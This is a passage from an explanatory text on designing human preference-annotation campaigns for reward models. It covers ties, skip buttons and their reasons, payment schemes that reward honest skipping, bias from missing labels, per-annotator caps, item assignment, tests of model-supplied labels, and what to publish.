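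Some campaigns avoid ties by forcing a choice, for example with an even number of grades. If annotators who see no difference choose at random, the result is on average the same as splitting ties evenly, but with more noise. If they choose by length instead, the reward model learns that bias, as in the earlier example. A tie button would prevent this, unless annotators used it to avoid deciding close comparisons.

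### Letting annotators skip without a reason

The main argument for a free skip is that it prevents forced guesses. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on 700 of 1,000 items and have no idea about the other 300. If they must answer everything, their overall accuracy is 78%, and by the earlier (2p − 1)² rule their labels contain as much information as 314 perfectly labelled items. If they skip the 300 items, the remaining 700 labels are worth 448 perfectly labelled items, even if nobody replaces the missing labels.

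This only holds if the uncertain labels are close to guesses. If annotators would get more than about 68% of the 300 difficult items right, including those labels is better. OpenAI's summarisation team found that low-confidence labels still improved its reward model, which fits this calculation if the labelers' uncertain choices were well above chance. Annotators therefore need to know how unsure they should be before skipping, and "skip if you would be guessing" is a better instruction than "skip if you are not certain".

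Organisers can also allow for guesses in the model. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor's response was random, whatever the clips showed. The predicted probability of any choice then never falls below 5%. This limits the penalty for a single label to 3.0 and stops one careless click from pushing two scores far apart. But the assumption treats every label as equally likely to be a guess, whereas a skip identifies an item on which the annotator would have guessed.

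Skips can also let annotators avoid distressing content. Because of ethical concerns, Watts and colleagues didn't use Karya's workers for their safety evaluation. They had GPT-4 judge the models' responses to prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and acknowledge that automated judgements may be biased. If a campaign needs people to judge such material, it can let them skip individual items.

Research ethics rules generally let participants withdraw without giving a reason. Many annotators are contractors, so these rules may not cover them, but the same reasoning applies to skips. Annotators agree to a batch without knowing what each item contains, and having to explain a skip could mean describing upsetting text or revealing something personal.

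Letting annotators skip items without an explanation also saves time, though usually not much. If annotators skip 1,000 items in a campaign and each explanation takes 20 seconds, the explanations take less than six hours in total. The effect on behaviour may matter more, because guessing is easier than skipping when a skip requires a written explanation and a label requires only a click.

### Asking why

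An organiser who doesn't ask why annotators skipped an item may choose the wrong remedy. An annotator who lacks the knowledge to judge an item needs a different one, but an incomprehensible item has to be fixed no matter who receives it.

In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024), three professional translators marked errors in German machine translations of English software texts. To skip a sentence, they had to select a reason: "source incomprehensible", "source ambiguous", "missing knowledge" or "other".

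In one trial, three translators received the same 50 sentences. One skipped seven, six for missing knowledge and one because the source was ambiguous. Another skipped a single sentence as incomprehensible. After the researchers removed every skipped sentence, 43 remained, so this one must have been among the first translator's seven, and the two gave different reasons for skipping it. The organiser should therefore treat a skip reason as one person's account of a difficulty, not as an objective diagnosis of the item.

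The researchers discussed the trial results with the translators and then gave each of them a separate set of 500 sentences. The translator who had skipped 14% of the trial sentences skipped only 6 (1.2%) this time, while the other skipped 20 (4%). The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but one translator may have received harder sentences. Including some of the same sentences in both sets would help show whether one translator was more reluctant to answer or had a harder set.

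Organisers may also ask for reasons because some people skip to avoid work, but asking won't do much to stop them, since clicking "missing knowledge" takes no effort. If a campaign pays the same for every comparison, and half take 5 minutes and half take 15, someone who skips all the long ones can complete 12 an hour instead of 6 and earn twice as much. Paying by the hour, or paying more for longer items, removes this incentive. If items are assigned at random, organisers can also compare annotators' skip rates on long items.

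A reasonable compromise is to let annotators choose a reason for skipping with one click, such as "needs specialist knowledge", "too long" or "upsetting", or leave it blank. The organiser then learns the cause of some skips, but shouldn't assume that the blank ones have the same causes in the same proportions. People may readily click "too long" but give no reason when they feel embarrassed or upset.

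The campaign's own records can fill in some of the gaps, since they show each item's topic and length and the time before a skip. An annotator who skips after two seconds can't have read the item carefully, while a skip after ten minutes suggests that the annotator tried. Annotators should have a separate button for reporting a broken item, because the problem affects everyone who would receive it next.

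### Paying people to admit ignorance

Annotators who earn a fixed amount per label lose money when they skip, so they have a reason to guess. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, devised a bonus that rewards people for skipping when they are unsure. The organiser chooses a threshold T, the level of confidence at which people should start answering. The bonus then changes with each hidden question whose answer is known:

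- a correct answer multiplies it by 1/T;
- a skip leaves it unchanged;
- a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

With three hidden questions, a threshold of one half and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with every correct answer.

For an annotator who is right with probability p, answering multiplies the expected bonus by p / T and skipping leaves it unchanged, so answering raises the expected bonus only if p is greater than the threshold T. With two options, a threshold of one half does not discourage guessing, because a blind guess is right half the time and leaves the expected bonus unchanged. With a threshold of 0.68, the break-even accuracy from the earlier example, a bonus of up to 80 cents would start at 25 cents and grow by 47% with every correct answer.

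A more lenient scheme would add up rewards for each hidden question, giving full pay for a correct answer, a share T of that for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. This also makes honest skipping the best choice, but it pays more to people who make no effort. With three two-option questions and a maximum of 80 cents, a random guesser would earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under the multiplying rule. Shah and Zhou prove that the multiplying rule is the only one that both encourages honest skipping and pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted hidden question wrong.

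An experiment on MTurk tested the multiplying bonus on nine tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary interface with fixed pay per correct answer, 35 could skip and received the multiplying bonus, and 35 also rated their confidence under a related payment rule. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at similar or lower total cost.

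Workers who could skip gave fewer labels, so the researchers also compared majority votes from groups of the same size, from 3 to 11 workers, on the five multiple-choice tasks. The groups that could skip had a lower error rate in most cases, often less than half that of the groups that could not.

The researchers call these experiments preliminary. The workers with a skip button also had a different payment rule, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The payment rule is also harsh, since someone who answers each of three hidden questions correctly 95% of the time still loses the whole bonus in 14% of cases. The theory assumes that workers care only about their average earnings, which is more plausible for a few cents than for a day's wages. Workers in the experiments also received a small fixed payment.

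A more serious obstacle for preference annotation is that questions of taste have no known answers. If the organiser used the researchers' own preferences as the correct answers, annotators would earn most by skipping whenever they expected to disagree. This would filter out minority tastes, so hourly pay is safer for such questions.

### How skips change the data

How much harm skips do depends on what they are related to. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

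- Labels are missing completely at random if skips have nothing to do with the items or the judgements, for example when a connection fails.
- They are missing at random if skips depend only on things the organiser has recorded, such as topic. Within each topic, the skipped items would have received the same mix of labels as the others.
- They are missing not at random if, even among items that look alike in the records, the skipped ones would have received different labels.

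Skips are "missing at random" when the organiser has recorded enough to correct for differences in how often annotators skip. The name is confusing, because annotators may still skip one topic far more often than another.

In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 items, 300 are technical. Annotators skip 5% of the everyday items and 50% of the technical ones, and the organiser doesn't reissue skipped items. If the campaign requires two labels per item, an item gets both only if neither annotator skips it.

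| | Issued | Left with one label required | Left with two labels required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday items | 700 | 665 | 632 |
| Technical items | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| Technical share | 30% | 18% | 11% |

Double annotation makes the loss worse if the two annotators skip independently, because only a quarter of the technical items (0.5 × 0.5) remain. If both always skipped the same items, the technical share would stay at 18%.

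Losing these items also inflates the agreement rate. If two annotators agree on 80% of everyday items and 60% of technical ones, the rate for the full set would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. Among the items that have two labels, it is 78%. The campaign looks more reliable only because many of the difficult items are missing. Berger and colleagues also removed skipped sentences before calculating agreement, so their figures describe only the 43 trial sentences that all three translators felt able to judge.

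If skips depend only on topic, reweighting by topic corrects the bias. With one label per item, each technical label gets a weight of 300 / 150 = 2 and each everyday label a weight of 700 / 665 = 1.05. This restores the technical share to 30%, but the 815 labels are then about as precise as 748 equally weighted ones.

Shah and Zhou warn that skipped labels are not missing at random, because skipping is related to difficulty. Reweighting by topic can then make the estimate less accurate. Suppose that, in the same campaign, model A writes fluent technical answers with errors that only specialists notice. Models A and B each win half the everyday items. Annotators label the 150 technical items they find easy, and A wins 60% of them. A specialist would prefer A on only 30% of the 150 technical items they skipped.

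A's true share over all 1,000 items is about 48.5%, so B is slightly better. A's share of the collected labels is 51.8%, and reweighting by topic raises this to 53% because it counts the easy technical items twice in place of the difficult ones.

The organiser can't detect this from the labels alone. Counting all skipped items as wins for B, then all as wins for A, shows only that A's true share is between 42% and 61%. A small follow-up is more informative. If specialists label 50 randomly chosen items from the 150 that annotators skipped, the standard error of A's share on the skipped items is at most about 6.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 30% from 60%.

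Reissuing skipped items is better still because it fills many of the gaps during the campaign. If each new annotator has an independent 50% chance of skipping a technical item, about 38 of the 300 will still have no label after three people have seen them. The organiser can send those to specialists. Replacement labels come from people who were willing to judge the item, which is good if they were willing because they know the subject. It is less good on a disputed political question, where they may hold stronger views than everyone else.

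Removing items after annotation can have the same effect as skips. Wang and colleagues removed items marked "neither response is valid" from HelpSteer3-Preference. If models fail most often on difficult prompts, this made the dataset easier than the original set of prompts.

### When the instructions say to skip

Organisers sometimes tell annotators what to skip. In *Modeling human preference*, Butenko describes leading the annotation of a dataset for the 2025 edition of ELOQUENT, a research project that tests language models. The dataset contains 1,242 pairs of answers from five models in the Llama, Claude and GPT families.

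Experienced annotators compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and usually justified each choice in two or three sentences. Besides picking one of the two answers, they could choose "both are good", "both are bad" or "I don't know". These options separate most of the meanings that PARIKSHA combined in one button. Annotators could also answer "I don't know" on one criterion, such as truthfulness, and still judge the others.

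A comparison took about 10 to 15 minutes on average. The organisers told annotators to skip any that would take more than 30 minutes or needed university-level knowledge of a particular field. They introduced the daily cap of 30 tasks because some people completed far more than others. At the average speed, 30 tasks would take five to seven and a half hours, so the cap probably affected only people who worked fast or worked very long days.

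The skipping rule is sensible for annotators without specialist training, and publishing a rule is better than leaving annotators to invent their own. But it systematically excludes the same kinds of items, so the dataset contains little information about preferences on specialist questions. Slow readers will also reach the 30-minute limit after less text than fast readers. If one model tends to write very long answers, annotators will mostly judge it on its shorter ones, which could help or hurt its ranking.

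The dataset also shows why anyone who tests a model on such labels should take care with ties. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted which answer people preferred. It matched the human label 49.6% of the time on overall quality but only 17.95% on truthfulness and on safety. Ties may explain part of the low scores, because random guesses would be right about half the time if every label favored one answer. Most pairs of answers from current models are probably both safe, so many safety labels may have been "both are good", which a model that always picks a winner would get wrong. Butenko takes the results as a sign of how hard human preferences are to predict, but reporting accuracy separately for ties and for clear preferences would show how much of the low scores comes from ties.

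### People who leave

An annotator who leaves has in effect skipped every remaining item. Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* how far workers got in tasks that the team ran in 2019 on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight. Each task had up to five pages and asked workers to classify app reviews, for example by whether a review would help the app's developers.

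Of the 711 people who started, 51% completed all five pages and 21% stopped after one. These figures overstate how many people chose to quit, because the first page was an entry test. The team counted 555 people as contributors, so the other 156 either never got past the test or failed the quality checks. Some workers may also have stopped because others had finished the available items.

Only 32% of workers completed all the pages when they judged whether single sentences were helpful, compared with 71% when they sorted sentences into several categories. Both tasks paid two cents per judgement, so the pay rate doesn't explain the difference. Workers got more test questions wrong in the tasks about helpfulness, so more of them may have been turned away.

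About half as many people completed the last page as the first. If everyone had seen the items in the same order, the last items would have received about half as many labels as the first. Showing each annotator the items in a random order spreads this loss evenly over the items. But the people who stay still supply a larger share of the labels, so drop-out also lowers the effective number of annotators.

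Without a skip button, an annotator who can't bear to read an item must either guess or leave, and if they leave, the campaign loses every label they would have given afterwards. Organisers should record the last item each person saw. If many people leave at the same item, it may be broken or upsetting.

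## Setting the choices together in one campaign

Suppose an organiser wants 10,000 comparisons from an open pool, with two labels on each, a cap of 100 labels per person, and the option to skip without giving a reason. Each setting is reasonable on its own, but it also affects how much the others cost and how well they work.

### Sizing the campaign

The organiser can work out most of the plan by guessing how many annotators will reach the cap, how often people will skip items, and how often two annotators will agree. For this campaign, the guesses are that 40% of annotators reach the cap and the rest average 25 labels, that people skip 10% of the items they see, and that two annotators agree 72% of the time.

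| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10,000 × 2 | 20,000 |
| Fewest possible annotators | 20,000 / 100 | 200 |
| Average labels per person | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 25 | 55 |
| Likely number of annotators | 20,000 / 55 | 364 |
| Items to offer, counting repeats | 20,000 / 0.9 | about 22,200 |
| Third labels, one per disagreement | 10,000 × 0.28 | 2,800 |

Including the third labels, the campaign needs 22,800 labels, about 25,300 offers and 415 people. At five minutes per offer, the work takes roughly 2,100 hours.

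The first guess matters most. If only 20% of people reach the cap, the average falls to 40 labels and the campaign needs 570 people instead of 415. A pilot with a few dozen annotators would give better estimates.

The limit per annotator also slows the campaign. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) note in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that a few eager workers will complete an enormous number of tasks if nothing stops them. With a limit, the organiser has to wait for new people to arrive.

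### Assigning items

Whenever an annotator is ready for an item, the software can follow these steps:

1. End the session if this person has already given 100 labels or seen 200 items.
2. List the items that still lack a label. Leave out those this person has already seen and those whose missing labels other people are working on.
3. Draw one item at random and reserve it for 30 minutes.
4. Show the two answers in random order and save the order.
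5. If the annotator chooses an answer, save the label. If it is the item's second label and differs from the first, request a third.
6. If the annotator skips, save the skip and return the item to the draw for other people.
7. If three people have skipped the item, send it to specialists.
8. If the 30 minutes pass without a label or a skip, record that the annotator left and return the item to the draw.

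Existing tools contain parts of this procedure. *SHADE* (2024) describes a tool for labelling entries from a Dungeons & Dragons wiki. The tool stores "completed" and "skipped" separately and keeps showing the same entry until the annotator completes or skips it. Reloading the page therefore doesn't count as a skip, and the organisers can list the entries that annotators found hard. *Callico* (2024), a platform on which volunteers annotate scanned documents, returns unassigned tasks to the pool and lets managers filter tasks by status, including "skipped".

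The draw in step 3 affects what the organiser has if the money runs out. With a random draw, stopping after 10,000 labels would leave about 3,200 items with two labels, 3,600 with one and 3,200 with none. Drawing the items with the fewest labels first would give every item one label by then. But all the first labels would come from annotators who arrived early and all the second labels from those who arrived later, so a change in the pool would look like disagreement. Releasing the items in random batches of 1,000 avoids both problems, because half the items would be complete at the halfway point.

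Random assignment also has theoretical support. Karger and colleagues study a plan that randomly assigns all tasks in advance, giving each task the same number of workers and each worker the same number of tasks. They prove that, for the least favourable mix of workers, no other scheme can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, even if it adapts to the answers as they arrive. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) uses the same random plan.

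The result depends on workers being unknown to the organiser and leaving after one batch. An organiser who can identify good workers and call them back may do better by adapting who gets which items. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) assigns each image to the worker with the highest estimated skill for it, up to a cap, and reports that this made annotation more efficient. The method is risky for preferences because, like filtering by agreement, it penalises minority tastes.

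### Whether skips count towards the cap

If skips count towards a cap of 100 items, an annotator who skips ten can label only 90, which gives people paid per label even more reason to guess rather than skip.

If skips don't count toward an annotator's limit and nothing else restricts them, annotators can choose which items they vote on. Suppose 5% of the comparisons concern a political dispute, and someone wants to vote only on those. To find 100, this person would have to look through about 2,000 items. At two seconds each, the 1,900 skips would take just over an hour.

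It is better to leave skips out of the cap and set a separate limit on items seen, such as the 200 in step 1. Someone who skips 10% of items reaches 100 labels after seeing about 111, well within that limit. The person looking for political items would find about ten before reaching it. An annotator who sees 200 items without reaching the cap may have received many outside their knowledge, so the organiser should look at the record before assuming bad faith.

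Under this rule, annotators paid per label would still lose money by skipping. At $2 per label and five minutes per item, an annotator who never skips earns $24 an hour, while one who reads every item and skips 10% earns $21.60.

Annotators also need a tie button so that they don't skip items whose answers are equally good. In *GitRanking* (2022), eight people compared pairs of software topics to decide which was more general. They could mark a tie or press "skip" when unsure and receive a new pair.

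The number of items that reach the specialists shows whether skips cluster on certain items. If every item had the same 10% chance of a skip each time it was shown, about 37 of the 10,000 would collect three skips before two labels. If people skipped 55% of the time on a tenth of the items and 5% of the time on the rest, about 395 would, and the organiser would need a real budget for specialists. The overall skip rate on first showing is 10% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

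### Where the settings conflict

A low cap on labels per person leaves little evidence about each annotator. Suppose the organiser tries to detect random clickers by checking how often their labels match the other label on the same item. Careful annotators match 72% of the time and clickers 50%. With 100 labels per person, requiring at least 62 matches wrongly removes about 1% of careful annotators and lets through about 1% of clickers. With 25 labels, requiring at least 16 matches removes 13% of careful annotators and lets through 11% of clickers. In this campaign, 60% of the pool averages only 25 labels per person.

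Karger and colleagues give a more general version of this limit. They measure the quality of a crowd by q, the workers' average value of (2p − 1)², the earlier measure of the information in a label. Their algorithm estimates how reliable each worker is and weights the answers accordingly. It can beat a simple majority vote only if

(labels per item − 1) × (labels per worker − 1) × q² > 1

Suppose 60% of the pool are right 83% of the time and the other 40% guess, so q is about 0.26. With two labels per item, each worker must label at least 16 items for the weighting to help. A cap of 10 items per worker is too low for that, but a cap of 100 is well above the minimum. Raising the cap beyond 100 helps little, because the error term in the formula falls from 6.3 at a cap of 30 to 3.6 at a cap of 100 and can never go below 3. The theory assumes that every item has a correct answer and is equally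 hard, so it is at best a rough guide for preferences.

Open entry combined with a cap gives fast workers a reason to open more accounts. Karger and colleagues considered it impossible to stop a worker from starting again under a new name. Someone with five accounts could supply 500 labels, or 2.5% of the total instead of 0.5%. Double annotation would be affected much less, since random assignment would give this person both labels on only about five items.

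In an open pool without identity checks, a low cap on labels per annotator may hide concentration instead of preventing it, because one person can work under several accounts. With a higher cap, such as 500, that person could give 500 labels under one name, and the organiser could see this and reduce the weight of those labels. A low cap works best when the organiser can apply it to people, for example by allowing one payment account each.

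Skips disturb the balance that random assignment is meant to create. Karger and colleagues analyse a plan that requires workers to finish their whole batch, and suggest paying only for complete batches. A worker who skipped one item would then lose the pay for the whole batch, unless a skip counted as finishing the item.

Skips also distort comparisons between annotators. In the earlier example with everyday and technical items, an annotator who skips every technical item would have an agreement rate of 80%, while an equally careful colleague who skips nothing would have 74%. Ranking annotators by overall agreement would reward the one who skips difficult items, so the organiser should compare annotators within each type of item.

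### A small shared subset

Two people who each label 100 of the 10,000 items have half an item in common on average, and about six in ten such pairs share none. When a pair shares no items, the organiser can't compare their choices directly but can link them through other annotators.

One remedy is to have everyone label the same ten items, hidden among the first 20 so that people who leave early see them too. With 364 annotators this adds about 3,600 labels, or 18%. Any two people then share at least ten items, unless they skip some.

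Ten items are still too few to judge one person, because the standard error of that person's agreement rate is about 14 percentage points. They are more useful for comparing groups. If 100 people came from a volunteer forum and 100 from a paid platform, the standard error of the difference between the groups on each shared item would be at most 7 points. The comparison would be fair because both groups judged the same answers.

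For the same price, the organiser could use 50 shared items and give each person ten of them. This would cover more topics and give about 73 labels per item, but any two people would have only about two items in common. In either design, each shared item should carry no more weight in training than any other item, or the reward model will learn mostly from the shared ones.

### Testing a model on sparse labels

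Many organisers want to know whether a language model could supply some of the labels. Earlier statistical tests of this required the same people to label every test item, which isn't possible in a campaign that has hundreds of annotators and limits how many items each can label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for data in which each person labels only a few items.

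The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, with three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels on each item with the model's and recalculates alpha. The model passes if the swap raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. If the human alpha were 0.44, which corresponds to 72% agreement when two answers are equally common, alpha could fall by just under 0.056. The calculation doesn't use annotators' identities, and in simulations the results hardly changed even when each annotator labelled only one item.

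The worked campaign can't use the test as it stands, because most items have only two labels. The 2,800 items with a third label are unsuitable too. The organiser requested that label because the first two differed, so these items are all split 2–1 and alpha would be about −0.33. A third label on a random sample of 300 items would solve this. About 84 of them would receive one anyway, so the sample would add about 216 labels.

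About 100 items were often enough in the experiments, but the simulations behind that figure mostly used six annotators per item and four possible answers. Omar and colleagues say that tasks with fewer annotators or only two answers need more items, so 300 is a safer number here.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). Counting each model's best result from up to five prompting methods raised this to 95 (47%), but that is somewhat generous, since each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. All the models passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

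Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even a model that answers at random can pass. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with people, such as trusting a confident tone.

A model can also pass the test by matching the majority's labels. On DICES, the set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when the test drew labels from the whole pool. When the researchers ran it separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. A stricter variant also fails models that raise agreement too much, since they may hide real differences between people.

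### What to record and publish

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists 25 questions for dataset makers to answer in writing, covering the task, the annotators, the platform and pay, the analysis, and the release. Several apply directly to this campaign, such as how individual responses relate to the published labels and whether annotators can later withdraw their data. None concerns caps, the number of labels per person or skips, so an organiser could answer all 25 and still leave out much of what other researchers need.

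| Record | What other researchers can do with it |
|---|---|
| A pseudonym for each annotator | Count labels per person, reweight them, and test a model on separate annotators |
| Every label before merging or filtering | Apply a different rule to disagreements |
| Every item shown, with answer order, time and outcome | Tell skips from departures and look for position bias |
| Skip rates by item type | Find out which items have too few labels |
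| Recruitment channels, caps, tests and removals | Work out whom the campaign left out |
| Pay per hour, including time spent on skipped items | Judge whether people had a reason to rush or guess |

Pay per label isn't enough, because crowdworkers do much of their work unpaid. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which, for every paid hour, workers spent another 18 minutes on unpaid tasks such as searching for jobs. They also cite an MTurk study in which counting unpaid time lowered the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour.

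Publishing more detail makes annotators easier to identify, as Díaz and colleagues warn. A pseudonym gives little protection if the same file contains a person's age, region and 100 written justifications. The organiser can publish broad age bands, or share the profiles only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. If annotators may withdraw their data, someone must keep a private list linking names to pseudonyms.

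Large developers publish much less than this. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It graded the answers to ten questions about human feedback on a scale from 0 to 4. Only the early reports on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama contained high-quality information, and later documents disclosed much less or nothing. Anthropic's early project was the only one examined that had published its preference data, about 160,000 comparisons.

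In its detailed Llama 2 report, Meta disclosed about 1.4 million comparisons but not how many people made them. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the average number of labels per person, let alone the effective number of annotators.

Chalkidis doubts that secrecy is the main reason for the decline. He suggests that developers now write more about reasoning and new capabilities, have little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on labels from models. These explanations are plausible, but a company could still publish a one-page summary. The grades are one researcher's judgement of documents available by September 2025, and a low grade shows only that a developer published little. The developer may still have kept good records.

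### Two aims, two sets of settings

An organiser collecting 20,000 labels to train a general assistant should make different choices from one collecting the same number to measure how two groups of people differ.

| Setting | Training a general assistant | Measuring differences between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Open, with checks for care and specialists for hard items | Sampled separately from each group |
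| Items | 19,000 | 200 |
| Labels per item | One, plus a second on 1,000 random items | 50 from each group |
| Cap | 200 | 40 |
| Fewest possible annotators | 100 | 500 |
| Skipped items | Offer to anyone, then to specialists | Offer to someone else in the same group |

For training, 1,000 double-labelled items are enough to estimate the agreement rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The other labels go to new items, where they improve a reward model more than second labels would. With NVIDIA's minimum of three labels per item, 20,000 labels would cover at most 6,666 items. Wang and colleagues also limited each item's context to 2,000 words, a simple way to reduce the number of items people might skip because of length.

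With 50 labels per group on an item, the difference between two groups has a standard error of up to 10 points. Only gaps of about 20 points or more would stand out, and about ten of the 200 items would show such a gap by chance even if the groups did not differ. The average difference across all items is much more precise, but its precision depends on how many people took part. If personal leanings have a standard deviation of 10 points, they alone give this average a standard error of 1.4 points with 100 people per group. With a cap of 40 labels per person, the organiser must recruit at least 250 people per group, which lowers that error to 0.9 points.

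Skips are a bigger risk in the second campaign. If one group skips political items more often than the other, differences in the remaining labels may reflect willingness to answer rather than taste. Reissuing skipped items within the same group keeps the label counts equal but doesn't remove this bias, so the organiser should also report each group's skip rate.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset lies between the two designs. Its annotators gave an average of 65 comparisons each, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 sets of answers. If ten labels on one set were split equally between two groups, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of up to 32 percentage points, so researchers can detect group differences only across many prompts. Zhang and colleagues also list the many conversations per annotator as a strength, because they help researchers study how to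 adapt a model to one person. A very low limit per annotator would have made such research impossible.

The campaign described at the start of this section suits neither aim especially well, so an organiser with both aims would do better to split the budget between two separate collections.
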